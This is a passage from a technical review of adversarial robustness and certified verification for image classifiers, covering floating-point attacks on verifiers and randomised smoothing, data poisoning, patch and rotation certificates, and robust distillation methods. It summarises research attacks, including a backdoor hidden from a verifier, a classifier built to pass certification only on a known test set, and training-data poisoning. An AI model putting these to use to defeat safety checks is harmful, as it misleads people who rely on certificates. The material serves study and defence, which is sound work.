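The proposed repair is to change every weight at random by up to one part in a billion before verification. The two huge terms then typically differ by tens of millions instead of cancelling, which swamps the 1. About half the time, this turns the backdoor off permanently. Otherwise the verifier can detect the switch, and it found the backdoor on 98.3% of test images. The classifier's accuracy stayed at 98.11%. The repair is specific to the attack by Zombori and colleagues, who expect other numerical attacks to be possible.

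Mistakes of this kind are hard to find by comparing verifiers. *Testing Neural Network Verifiers* (2024) notes that standard benchmarks have no known right answers. If one verifier certifies an image and no other finds a counterexample, nobody can tell whether the certificate is sound. The paper proposes test cases with hidden counterexamples, so any claim of robustness on them must be false.

### Rounding in randomised smoothing

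Rounding causes a different problem for smoothing. The proof relies on overlap between the distributions of noisy copies of two nearby images, but in floating-point arithmetic a base classifier can sometimes identify which image a noisy copy came from.

The digits lost in rounding can reveal an image value even after noise is added to it. Suppose numbers are rounded to three significant digits, the image value is 8.24 and the noise is 0.0312. The sum rounds to 8.27, and subtracting 8.24 and adding it back gives 8.27 again. If the image value is 0, the noisy value is 0.0312. Subtracting 8.24 then gives −8.21 after rounding, and adding it back gives 0.03 instead of 0.0312.

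*Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic* (Voráček and Hein, 2022) used this test as a base classifier for a single pixel value. Almost every noisy copy of 210/255 passes, but only 46% of the noisy copies of 0 do. With σ = 0.5 and 100,000 copies, smoothing certified a radius of 1.26 around 210/255, even though 0 is only 0.82 away and is classified differently.

The effect is much stronger for whole images. If each of 1,536 values has at most a 99% chance of being consistent with a neighbouring image, the chance that they all are is at most about two in ten million. For CIFAR-10, grouped into two classes, Voráček and Hein proved that a classifier can be certified at radius 3 on 1,000 test images and yet have an adversarial example within distance 1 of each one. They warn that a dishonest company could use such a classifier on a known test set and an ordinary network on everything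 else.

The repair works for inputs, such as image files, whose values come from a fixed set, and it takes essentially as long as ordinary smoothing. It assumes only a source of fair coin flips. On the ordinary classifiers tested, the corrected certificates were very similar to the old ones. Published smoothing results are therefore probably about right, and the repair matters most when the certifier doesn't trust the classifier's designer.

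### Forcing the classifier to abstain

Some systems accept an answer only if it has a certificate, and otherwise pass the image to a fallback, such as a human reviewer. An attacker can then do harm without causing a wrong answer, by overloading the reviewers or making an automatic system stop.

In *Certifiers Make Neural Networks Vulnerable to Availability Attacks* (2021), Tobias Lorenz, Marta Kwiatkowska and Mario Fritz poisoned training data to make certification fail on inputs carrying a trigger pattern. Poisoning 1% of the data was enough to send up to 100% of these inputs to the fallback used when certification fails.

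An attacker who cannot alter the training data can still push images towards a class boundary. With smoothing, a change of ℓ2 length d lowers the ideal certified radius by at most d. A system that requires a radius of r is therefore guaranteed to answer after such a change only if the original image has a radius of at least r + d. In the CIFAR-10 results of Sun and colleagues with σ = 0.5, 49.46% of images had correct answers certified at a radius of 0.5, but only 28.58% at a radius of 1.0. If the system requires a radius of 0.5 and the attacker can move an image by 0.5, only the 28.58% are guaranteed a correct, certified answer.

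### Using certificates to guide an attack

An attacker can also use a certificate to rule out places where no adversarial example exists. Cullen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Et Tu Certifications*, used this to find smaller adversarial examples just outside the certified region. Their attack first takes steps longer than the certified radius at each point, because a shorter step cannot change the predicted class. Once it reaches a misclassified image, it uses that image's certificate to move back towards the original. If the wrong class is certified within a radius of 0.3, the attack can move almost 0.3 back and the classifier is sure to still be wrong. Repeating this step makes the change to the original image smaller.

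Against a smoothed CIFAR-10 classifier with σ = 0.5, the new attack's median change was 0.83, compared with 0.92 for PGD, and it took about a quarter of the time. On ImageNet, the medians were 1.14 for the new attack and 2.05 for PGD. However, the new attack succeeded on only 63% of the ImageNet images, compared with 82% for PGD, and each median covers only that attack's successes. If PGD also succeeded on images that need larger changes, the comparison overstates the new attack's advantage.

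Cullen and colleagues recommend releasing only the class label. Hiding only the radius isn't enough, because anyone who knows σ and the vote shares can compute it. This helps against an attacker who can only submit images, but a white-box attacker can run the certification procedure privately. Secrecy also deprives honest users of the certificate. The attack never finds an adversarial example inside a valid radius. On CIFAR-10, the median change it made to an image was still 56% larger than the certified radius.

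### Poisoning the training data

A certificate describes the trained network, regardless of its training data. Akshay Mehra and colleagues exploited this in *How Robust are Randomized Smoothing based Defenses to Data Poisoning?* (2021). They slightly altered training images, keeping the correct labels, so that a network trained on them would have small certified radii for one class. Choosing the alterations is a nested optimisation problem because every change to the images also changes the trained network.

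The average certified radius of the target class fell by more than 30% on MNIST and CIFAR-10, even when the victim trained from scratch with SmoothAdv or MACER. The certificates were still valid, but they guaranteed robustness only to smaller perturbations. A defender who measures the radius of each class separately on trustworthy images could notice the drop, but might conclude that the class is just hard to recognise.

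Other certificates limit the effect of poisoned training data on the answer. Alexander Levine and Soheil Feizi split the training set into separate parts, train one network on each, and take a vote. One poisoned image can affect only one network, so it can narrow the winner's lead by at most two votes. If the winning class leads by 150 votes to 60, then 44 poisoned images cannot change the result. This guarantee doesn't cover changes to the image being classified.

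### When a constant answer is the mistake

Certified training rewards a network for assigning the same class to every image within the perturbation budget. If the budget is large enough to change what a person sees, that class is wrong for some of those images. On MNIST, a budget of 0.4 lets an attacker draw new strokes in 40% grey on the black background. Adding the missing strokes to a 3 can make a readable 8, but a network certified at that budget must still classify the image as a 3.

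In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020), Florian Tramèr, Jens Behrmann and colleagues attacked a network with a certified accuracy of 87% on MNIST at a perturbation budget of 0.4. They altered images within that budget so that people would label them differently but the network would not. The network's labels matched those of human labellers on only 60% of the images altered by an automatic method and 12% of those altered by hand. No verifier can detect these errors, because the proof requires the network's label to stay the same within the budget.

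A budget of 0.4 is larger than the usual 0.3 for MNIST, so the simplest solution is to certify smaller changes. This reduces the problem, but the right limit differs from image to image. Even at the standard CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255, Bartoldson and colleagues judged that attacks on their best network had made 7% of the test images invalid. A smaller budget also means that the certificate covers fewer attacks. Defenders have therefore tried to certify particular kinds of change that can be large but leave the subject recognisable.

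### Certificates for patches

Certificates for small pixel changes do not cover patch attacks. PatchCleanser (Chong Xiang and colleagues, 2022) defends against them by hiding parts of the picture behind masks, placed so that at least one covers the whole patch, wherever it is. If the classifier gives the same label under every mask, PatchCleanser returns that label. If not, it takes each mask that produced a minority label, adds every other mask in turn, and accepts that label only if the classifier gives it to all the double-masked pictures. If no minority label passes, it returns the majority label.

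If the classifier labels the clean picture correctly under every pair of masks, no patch can make PatchCleanser return a wrong label:

- The patch can't make every mask give the same wrong label, because one of the masks hides the patch and gives the correct label.
- A wrong minority label fails the second round, because adding the mask that hides the patch restores the correct label.
- If the wrong label has the majority, the correct label is in the minority. It passes the second round under the mask that hides the patch, whatever the second mask covers.

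PatchCleanser's proof works with any classifier, but checking every pair of masks takes a lot of computation. *CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) uses a single round in which k masks cover every possible patch position. The paper reports a certified accuracy of 75.5% on ImageNet for a patch covering 2% of the picture, compared with 62.1% for PatchCleanser. Both methods were tested with a vision transformer and had a clean accuracy of about 84%.

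The number of masked copies can still be large. In a picture 224 pixels wide, a 48-pixel mask fully covers a 32-pixel patch only if the patch's centre lies within a 16-pixel range. Covering every position once therefore takes 14 masks in each direction, or 196 in total. Covering each position six times, as in the experiments, takes 1,176 by the paper's formula.

CertMask's reasoning also has a gap. If the masked copies disagree and one class appears exactly k times, CertMask returns that class, assuming that these are the copies in which a mask hides the patch. An attacker could instead look for a weaker patch that makes exactly k of the copies where it is visible produce the same wrong label, which CertMask would then return. Lyu and colleagues prove how many masks it takes to cover the patch, but this does not rule out such an attack. With k = 1, fooling a single copy would be enough, yet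 this setting has the highest certified accuracy of the values of k they compare (78.6% for a 3% patch). PatchCleanser's certified accuracy figures are lower but safer to rely on.

Both methods assume one patch of limited size. A larger patch, or a second one elsewhere in the picture, is outside the guarantee.

### Certificates for brightness and rotation

When a change depends on only one or two numbers, smoothing can add noise to those numbers instead of to every pixel. Brightening a CIFAR-10 picture by 0.1 moves it an ℓ2 distance of 5.5, far beyond ordinary certified radii, but the amount of brightening is a single number. If the classifier votes over copies with random brightness changes of standard deviation 0.3, and 90% agree, the usual formula certifies every brightness change up to 0.38. This works because two brightness changes in a row add up to a single brightness change, provided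 that the program does not clip pixel values to the normal range in between.

Two rotations don't combine exactly into one, because the program has to estimate new pixel values after each. Turning a picture by 10° and then by 5° gives a slightly different result from turning it by 15°. *TSS* (2021), by Linyi Li and colleagues, deals with this by certifying the picture at many closely spaced angles. It then bounds the ℓ2 distance between the picture at any intermediate angle and the picture at the nearest certified angle. If the ordinary smoothing radius at the certified angle is larger than this bound, the certificate also covers the intermediate angles. On ImageNet, the method reached a certified accuracy of 30.4% for all rotations up to 30° in either direction.

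Each of these certificates covers only the kind of change in its proof. A brightness certificate applies when every pixel changes by the same amount, so it does not cover the uneven shading of the Shadow Attack. A rotation certificate does not apply if an attacker rotates an image and also puts a sticker on it, unless there is a proof of robustness to both changes together.

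## Learning from an adversarially trained teacher

Adversarial training works best with large networks, which need too much computing power for a phone. Certified training produces networks that a verifier can analyse, but they misclassify many more unaltered images than adversarially trained networks do. Researchers have used distillation to pass some of the strengths of adversarially trained networks on to smaller networks and to networks that a verifier can analyse.

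In the methods below, the teacher is usually robust before distillation starts, and the student trains on attacked images. Defensive distillation instead uses an ordinary, non-robust teacher and trains the student only on unaltered images.

### Adversarially robust distillation

Goldblum, Fowl and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Distillation*, introduced the first of these methods, ARD. For each training image, PGD searches for a change δ that raises the student's loss on the correct label. The student then learns to give the attacked image the probabilities that the teacher gives the unaltered one. If q stands for the teacher's probabilities and p for the student's, the loss is

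α · T² · KL( q(x) ‖ p(x + δ) ) + (1 − α) · L(x, y)

KL is the same divergence that TRADES uses, and L is the student's cross-entropy on the unaltered image. Both networks use the temperature T, and the factor T² compensates for the smaller gradients that a high temperature causes. Goldblum and colleagues usually set α to 1, which removes the second term.

The ARD experiments on CIFAR-10 used T = 30, but this does not lead to the inflated logits that made defensive distillation fail. The ARD teacher was trained at a temperature of 1, so its logits are of ordinary size. Two networks give the same probabilities at the same temperature only if their logits differ by a constant, so a student that matches this teacher also has logits of ordinary size. In defensive distillation, the teacher itself was trained at the high temperature.

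The student in the main experiments was MobileNetV2, a network designed for phones. It has about 5% as many weights as its WideResNet teacher and needs 1.4% as many arithmetic operations to classify an image. On CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255, the student trained with ARD had 50.42% accuracy under 20-step PGD, compared with 46.90% for the same network after ordinary PGD training and 56.61% for the teacher. Its clean accuracy was also about two points higher than with PGD training. On CIFAR-100, ARD raised robust accuracy from 22.80% to 27.64%, close to the teacher's 28.36%.

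ARD takes about as long as PGD training, 41 hours each in this experiment, because it still requires attacking the student at every step. Combining ARD with free training cut the time to about five hours and gave 37.07% robust accuracy, compared with 23.13% for free training without a teacher.

Some students were more robust than their teachers. A ResNet-18 teacher with 44.46% robust accuracy produced a ResNet-18 student with 51.21%. However, this teacher was unusually weak. The much smaller MobileNetV2 was more robust after the same training, and Rice and colleagues later got about 53% from a ResNet-18 by stopping training early. Robust overfitting had probably made the teacher less robust, and its soft labels may have protected the student from the same problem. De Palma notes that distilling a network into another of the same design can act as regularisation in both ordinary and adversarial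 training.

### Replacing every hard label

Zi, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Adversarial Robustness Distillation*, pointed out that the KL term of TRADES is already a kind of distillation, with the network as its own teacher. ARD brings in a better teacher but still uses the correct label in its attack and in its second term. Their method, RSLAD, uses the teacher's probabilities everywhere:

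(1 − α) · KL( q(x) ‖ p(x) ) + α · KL( q(x) ‖ p(x + δ) )

The attack finds the δ that maximises the second divergence, and the temperature stays at 1. The results are for two small networks on CIFAR-10, with a perturbation limit of 8/255. The teacher, a WideResNet trained with TRADES, has 84.92% clean accuracy and 53.08% robust accuracy under AutoAttack.

| Training method | ResNet-18, clean | ResNet-18, AutoAttack | MobileNetV2, clean | MobileNetV2, AutoAttack |
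|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 83.38% | 45.83% | 82.48% | 46.32% |
| TRADES | 81.93% | 49.23% | 80.57% | 47.17% |
| ARD | 83.93% | 49.19% | 83.20% | 48.34% |
| RSLAD | 83.38% | 51.49% | 83.40% | 50.17% |

The AutoAttack results are good evidence that the gains do not come from gradient masking. They also show that ARD on ResNet-18 is no more robust than TRADES, which needs no teacher, although ARD's clean accuracy is two points higher.

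RSLAD used 300 training epochs, while the other methods used the settings from their original papers (200 epochs for ARD). Some of RSLAD's lead over ARD could therefore come from longer training. Longer training would not have helped plain PGD, whose ResNet-18 fell from 45.83% at its best to 43.64% at the end. RSLAD lost only 0.17 points, so it showed little robust overfitting.

### What a student learns from clean images alone

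Training would take much less compute if a student could become robust just by copying a robust teacher on unaltered images. Melis and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 with students of the same design as their PGD-trained teachers. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then accuracy under AutoAttack.

| Network | Budget 2/255 | Budget 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 88.67% / 72.41% | 78.95% / 42.48% |
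| Student matching the teacher on clean images | 89.89% / 30.72% | 81.32% / 0.52% |
| Student matching the teacher on attacked images | 88.64% / 73.62% | 77.08% / 41.64% |
| RSLAD student | 87.88% / 73.32% | 76.47% / 42.38% |
| Student matching the teacher's features on attacked images | 89.52% / 73.55% | 78.95% / 37.49% |

At 8/255, the student trained only on clean images lost almost all of the teacher's robustness, though its clean accuracy was slightly higher than the teacher's. Matching the teacher on 50,000 photographs constrained the student's output only at those points, and nothing else in its training kept the output constant 8/255 away from them.

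Goldblum and colleagues had earlier found a case where students trained only on clean images inherited most of their teacher's robustness. Students of their ResNet-18 teacher kept 38.21% to 40.13% accuracy under PGD, compared with the teacher's 44.46%. But with a PGD-trained WideResNet as the teacher, the student kept only 5.46%, and on CIFAR-100 only 1.30%. Even with the ResNet-18 teacher, giving the correct labels 5% of the weight in the loss lowered the student's robust accuracy from 38.21% to 9.65%.

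The WideResNet's student had a clean accuracy of 92.49%, eight points above its teacher's. It had apparently learned to classify photographs as an ordinary network does, probably because the large teacher fitted its training images so closely that its probabilities on them contained little information beyond the correct labels.

The same set of experiments makes it possible to separate the effect of the teacher from the effect of the attacked images. These are robust accuracies under 20-step PGD for MobileNetV2 students with a ResNet-18 teacher:

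| Teacher | Student sees clean images | Student sees attacked images |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.0% | 44.61% |
| Adversarial training | 38.21% | 50.22% |

The top left cell is essentially defensive distillation, and it offers no protection. PGD training without a teacher gives 46.90%, so a robust teacher adds about three points and an ordinary one subtracts two. Distillation can therefore improve adversarial training, but it is a poor defence without it. Only the 38.21% result suggests otherwise, and it comes from a weaker attack than AutoAttack and the most favourable teacher tested.

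### Lower temperatures and changing teachers

Low-temperature distillation, from Erh-Chung Chen and Che-Rung Lee, also combines soft labels with adversarial training. It uses a fairly low temperature for the teacher and a different, fixed one for the student, and aims to get informative labels without the gradient masking of defensive distillation. It is unclear how much the exact temperature matters. In Goldblum and colleagues' clean-image experiments, robust accuracy was 35.44% at T = 1 and between 38.21% and 38.65% at every temperature tried from 10 to 100.

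*CIARD* (2025) tries to recover clean accuracy with a second teacher. An ordinary network, with probabilities c, guides the student on unaltered images, and a robust network guides it on attacked ones:

α · KL( p(x) ‖ c(x) ) + β · KL( p(x + δ) ‖ q(x + δ) ) − λ · KL( p(x + δ) ‖ c(x + δ) )

The third term applies only to attacked images that the ordinary teacher misclassifies. Its minus sign rewards the student for moving away from that teacher's answer, which does not always lead to the correct one. Suppose the ordinary teacher gives three classes probabilities of 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05, and the second class is correct. The reward is largest if the student puts all its probability on the third class, so the robust teacher is needed to correct this.

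The robust teacher stays fixed for the first 50 of 300 epochs, then trains on the attacked images with their correct labels. Without this training, its accuracy on those images would decline as the student changes, because the attack depends on the student.

With a MobileNetV2 student on CIFAR-10, this method reached 89.51% clean accuracy and 59.10% under FGSM, compared with 83.43% and 57.03% for ARD. MTARD, an earlier method with two teachers, had reached 89.26% and 57.84%, so most of the gain in clean accuracy seems to come from having a second teacher. FGSM is a weak attack, so the 59.10% is not comparable with the AutoAttack figures above.

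In *CARD*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) update the teacher only after the student has finished a first round of distillation. They freeze the student and train the teacher to match it in two ways. On attacked images, the teacher learns to reproduce the student's output on the clean version. On clean images, it learns to reproduce the student's output on a version altered, within the budget, to make the correct class more likely. The improved teacher then trains the same student for a second round.

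A weaker student could pass its mistakes to a stronger teacher. Li and colleagues prove a sufficient condition for the teacher to keep its correct answers, and the helpful changes make the student's errors less common. Finding those changes requires the correct label, so some of the feedback is label information that reaches the teacher through the student. The researchers report better robustness in most of their tests on three datasets, and clean accuracy was generally preserved.

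### CC-Dist

The methods so far produce students that withstand attacks, but they provide no proof of robustness. De Palma wanted students that a verifier can certify, and used the teacher to recover some of the clean accuracy that certified training loses. His method, CC-Dist, compares the networks' features (the values that enter the last layer) instead of their output probabilities.

Let tᵢ be the teacher's i-th feature on the unaltered image. The ideal loss would be the largest squared distance between the teacher's features and the student's features anywhere within the budget. That is as hard to compute as the worst-case classification loss, so CC-Dist mixes an attack with interval bounds. For each feature, it starts from the student's value on the attacked image and moves a fraction α of the way towards the IBP lower limit, which gives lᵢ, and the same fraction towards the upper limit,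 which gives uᵢ. The distillation loss is

R = Σᵢ max{ (lᵢ − tᵢ)², (uᵢ − tᵢ)² }

Only the two ends need to be checked, because the squared distance from a fixed number is always largest at one end of an interval. Suppose the teacher's feature is 1.0, the student's feature on the attacked image is 0.8, and the IBP limits are 0.2 and 1.6. With α = 0.5, l is 0.5 and u is 1.2, so this feature adds 0.25 to the loss. It would add 0.04 with α = 0 and 0.64 with α = 1.

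The full loss adds R to that of CC-IBP, which computes cross-entropy from margins mixed in the same way:

L(CC-IBP) + β · R, with β = 5 / (number of features)

Both parts use the same α. Since the last layer is affine, the mixed limits on the features give exactly the mixed margins that CC-IBP needs. The teacher has the same seven-layer design as the student and trains with ten-step PGD. These are averages over six runs, with clean accuracy first and certified accuracy second:

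| Task | CC-IBP, no teacher | CC-Dist |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 79.83% / 63.51% | 81.59% / 64.43% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 54.13% / 34.89% | 55.18% / 35.05% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 41.31% / 26.45% | 43.86% / 27.61% |
| ImageNet at 64 × 64, 1/255 | 26.41% / 13.56% | 28.62% / 14.12% |

Among the improvements, the 95% confidence intervals overlap only for certified accuracy at 8/255, where the teacher made no clear difference. Similar loss functions also helped other certified training methods at the smaller perturbation budgets.

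The teacher's robustness matters at 2/255. In single runs, CC-Dist certified 64.60% of images with a PGD-trained teacher and 62.52% with a normally trained one, below the 63.50% it certified without a teacher. Clean accuracy was similar with either teacher. But a more robust teacher isn't always better. On TinyImageNet, a ResNet-18 teacher was almost four points more accurate than the usual one on both clean and attacked images, yet its student had lower clean and certified accuracy. De Palma suggests that this teacher may have needed longer training.

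### AD-CERT

Melis and colleagues used a simpler loss. Their method, AD-CERT, takes a weighted average of distillation on attacked images, as in ARD, and the ordinary IBP loss:

(1 − α) · KL( q(x) ‖ p(x + δ) ) + α · L(IBP)

The loss uses the teacher only in its first term and the interval bounds only in its second. Replacing the teacher's probabilities with the correct label turns the first term into the ordinary PGD loss and the method into MTL-IBP, so comparing the two methods shows what the soft labels add. With soft labels, the first term is no longer a lower bound on the worst-case loss, but this does not affect the certificates.

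Melis and colleagues prove a lemma about the margins that each kind of label encourages. The distillation term is lowest when the student's probabilities on the attacked image equal the teacher's on the clean one. The best margin between the logits of classes i and j is then

zᵢ − zⱼ = log( qᵢ(x) / qⱼ(x) )

If the teacher gives three classes probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the student's cross-entropy is lowest when its logit for the first class exceeds the other two by 1.25 and 1.95. With a hard label, the cross-entropy keeps falling as these margins grow and never reaches zero. If the student gives the first class a probability of 0.9, training on the soft label therefore lowers that class's logit, while training on a hard label would still raise it.

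They argue that a finite target gives a smoother loss and suits certified training better. This is plausible, since larger network weights tend to widen interval bounds. But the lemma covers only the distillation term. The IBP term, which has half the weight at 8/255, uses hard labels and keeps falling as margins grow. The lemma also does not prove that certified accuracy will improve.

### How the two certified methods compare

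AD-CERT certifies slightly more images than CC-Dist but has lower clean accuracy. The first two columns of results below use each method's own best settings. For the last two, Melis and colleagues used the same software, teacher, training settings and verifier for both methods. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then certified accuracy.

| Task | AD-CERT, own settings | CC-Dist, own settings | AD-CERT, shared settings | CC-Dist, shared settings |
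|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 79.21% / 65.08% | 81.55% / 64.60% | 79.21% / 65.20% | 81.04% / 59.80% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 53.69% / 35.84% | 55.13% / 35.52% | 53.49% / 35.60% | 54.32% / 34.55% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 40.06% / 28.19% | 43.78% / 27.88% | 41.38% / 27.68% | 43.79% / 23.57% |

CC-Dist did much worse in the controlled comparison, where nearly all the shared settings were those chosen for AD-CERT. At 2/255, its accuracy under AutoAttack was 69.97%, higher than AD-CERT's 68.38% and close to the 70.71% that De Palma had measured. Its students were about as resistant to attack as before, but the verifier could certify fewer of the images. Melis and colleagues acknowledge that more tuning and a different teacher could narrow the gap. Comparing the methods under their own settings is probably fairer, and there the certified accuracies differ by less than half a percentage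 point.

De Palma had also tried matching logits instead of features, but certified accuracy at 2/255 was lower, at 63.65% compared with 64.60%. His version mixed interval bounds into the distillation term, whereas AD-CERT keeps them separate, so this result does not contradict AD-CERT's success. When Melis and colleagues added a clean-image term like RSLAD's to AD-CERT, certified accuracy fell by an average of 0.6 percentage points.

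On MNIST, AD-CERT certified 98.53% of images at a perturbation budget of 0.1 and 93.98% at 0.3. It beat TAPS, the best earlier method in the comparison, by 0.01 and 0.03 percentage points respectively.

Melis and colleagues describe AD-CERT as the best method for ReLU networks on all five tasks, but carefully tuned older methods have since become strong competitors. Kaulen and colleagues' version of MTL-IBP, which uses no teacher, reaches 30.67% certified accuracy on TinyImageNet, about 2.5 points more than AD-CERT, with almost the same clean accuracy. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, it reaches 64.54%, about half a point less than AD-CERT. AD-CERT had much less tuning, so it may have more room to improve.

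### How much the certified student owes to its teacher

At 8/255, AD-CERT averaged 35.78% certified accuracy over three runs, compared with 35.05% for MTL-IBP. The soft labels seem to add about 0.7 points, although the MTL-IBP runs varied by about as much.

That gain depends little on how robust the teacher is. Melis and colleagues tried four adversarially trained teachers whose accuracy under AutoAttack ranged from 35.93% to 42.55%, and the students' certified accuracy stayed between 35.21% and 35.84%. With a teacher that had no adversarial training, it was 35.37%. At this budget, the main benefit may come from soft labels in general. De Palma found instead that a teacher without adversarial training does harm, but that result was for the smaller budget and for feature matching.

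Whether the teacher is given the clean or the attacked image also matters little. Giving AD-CERT's teacher the attacked image lowered certified accuracy from 35.85% to 35.03%. Both Goldblum and colleagues and De Palma also got slightly less robust students this way.

The certified students remain less accurate than their teachers on all but the easiest tasks. These are the pairs behind AD-CERT's best results, with clean accuracy first and accuracy under AutoAttack second. (The CIFAR-10 teacher at 8/255 is a different network from the one in the clean-image experiment.)

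| Task | Teacher | Student | Student, certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 99.47% / 98.97% | 99.25% / 98.55% | 98.53% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 99.43% / 93.83% | 98.85% / 94.64% | 93.98% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 88.67% / 72.41% | 79.21% / 68.39% | 65.08% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 73.55% / 41.99% | 53.69% / 36.69% | 35.84% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 46.78% / 33.16% | 40.06% / 31.14% | 28.19% |

Clean accuracy drops the most. At a perturbation budget of 8/255, the student loses almost 20 points of clean accuracy but only 5.3 points of accuracy under AutoAttack. CC-Dist's student loses 23 points of clean accuracy at the same budget, compared with its teacher's 78.16%.

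The verifier certified none of the first ten images for any of these teachers within the time limit. Ten images are too few to support Melis and colleagues' statement that the teachers' certified accuracy is about zero. A network with a certified accuracy of 25% would still fail on all ten about one time in eighteen. Using 500 images for each teacher, De Palma certified almost none for his CIFAR-10 teachers but 17.4% for his TinyImageNet teacher. The TinyImageNet teacher's student reached 32.6% on the same images.
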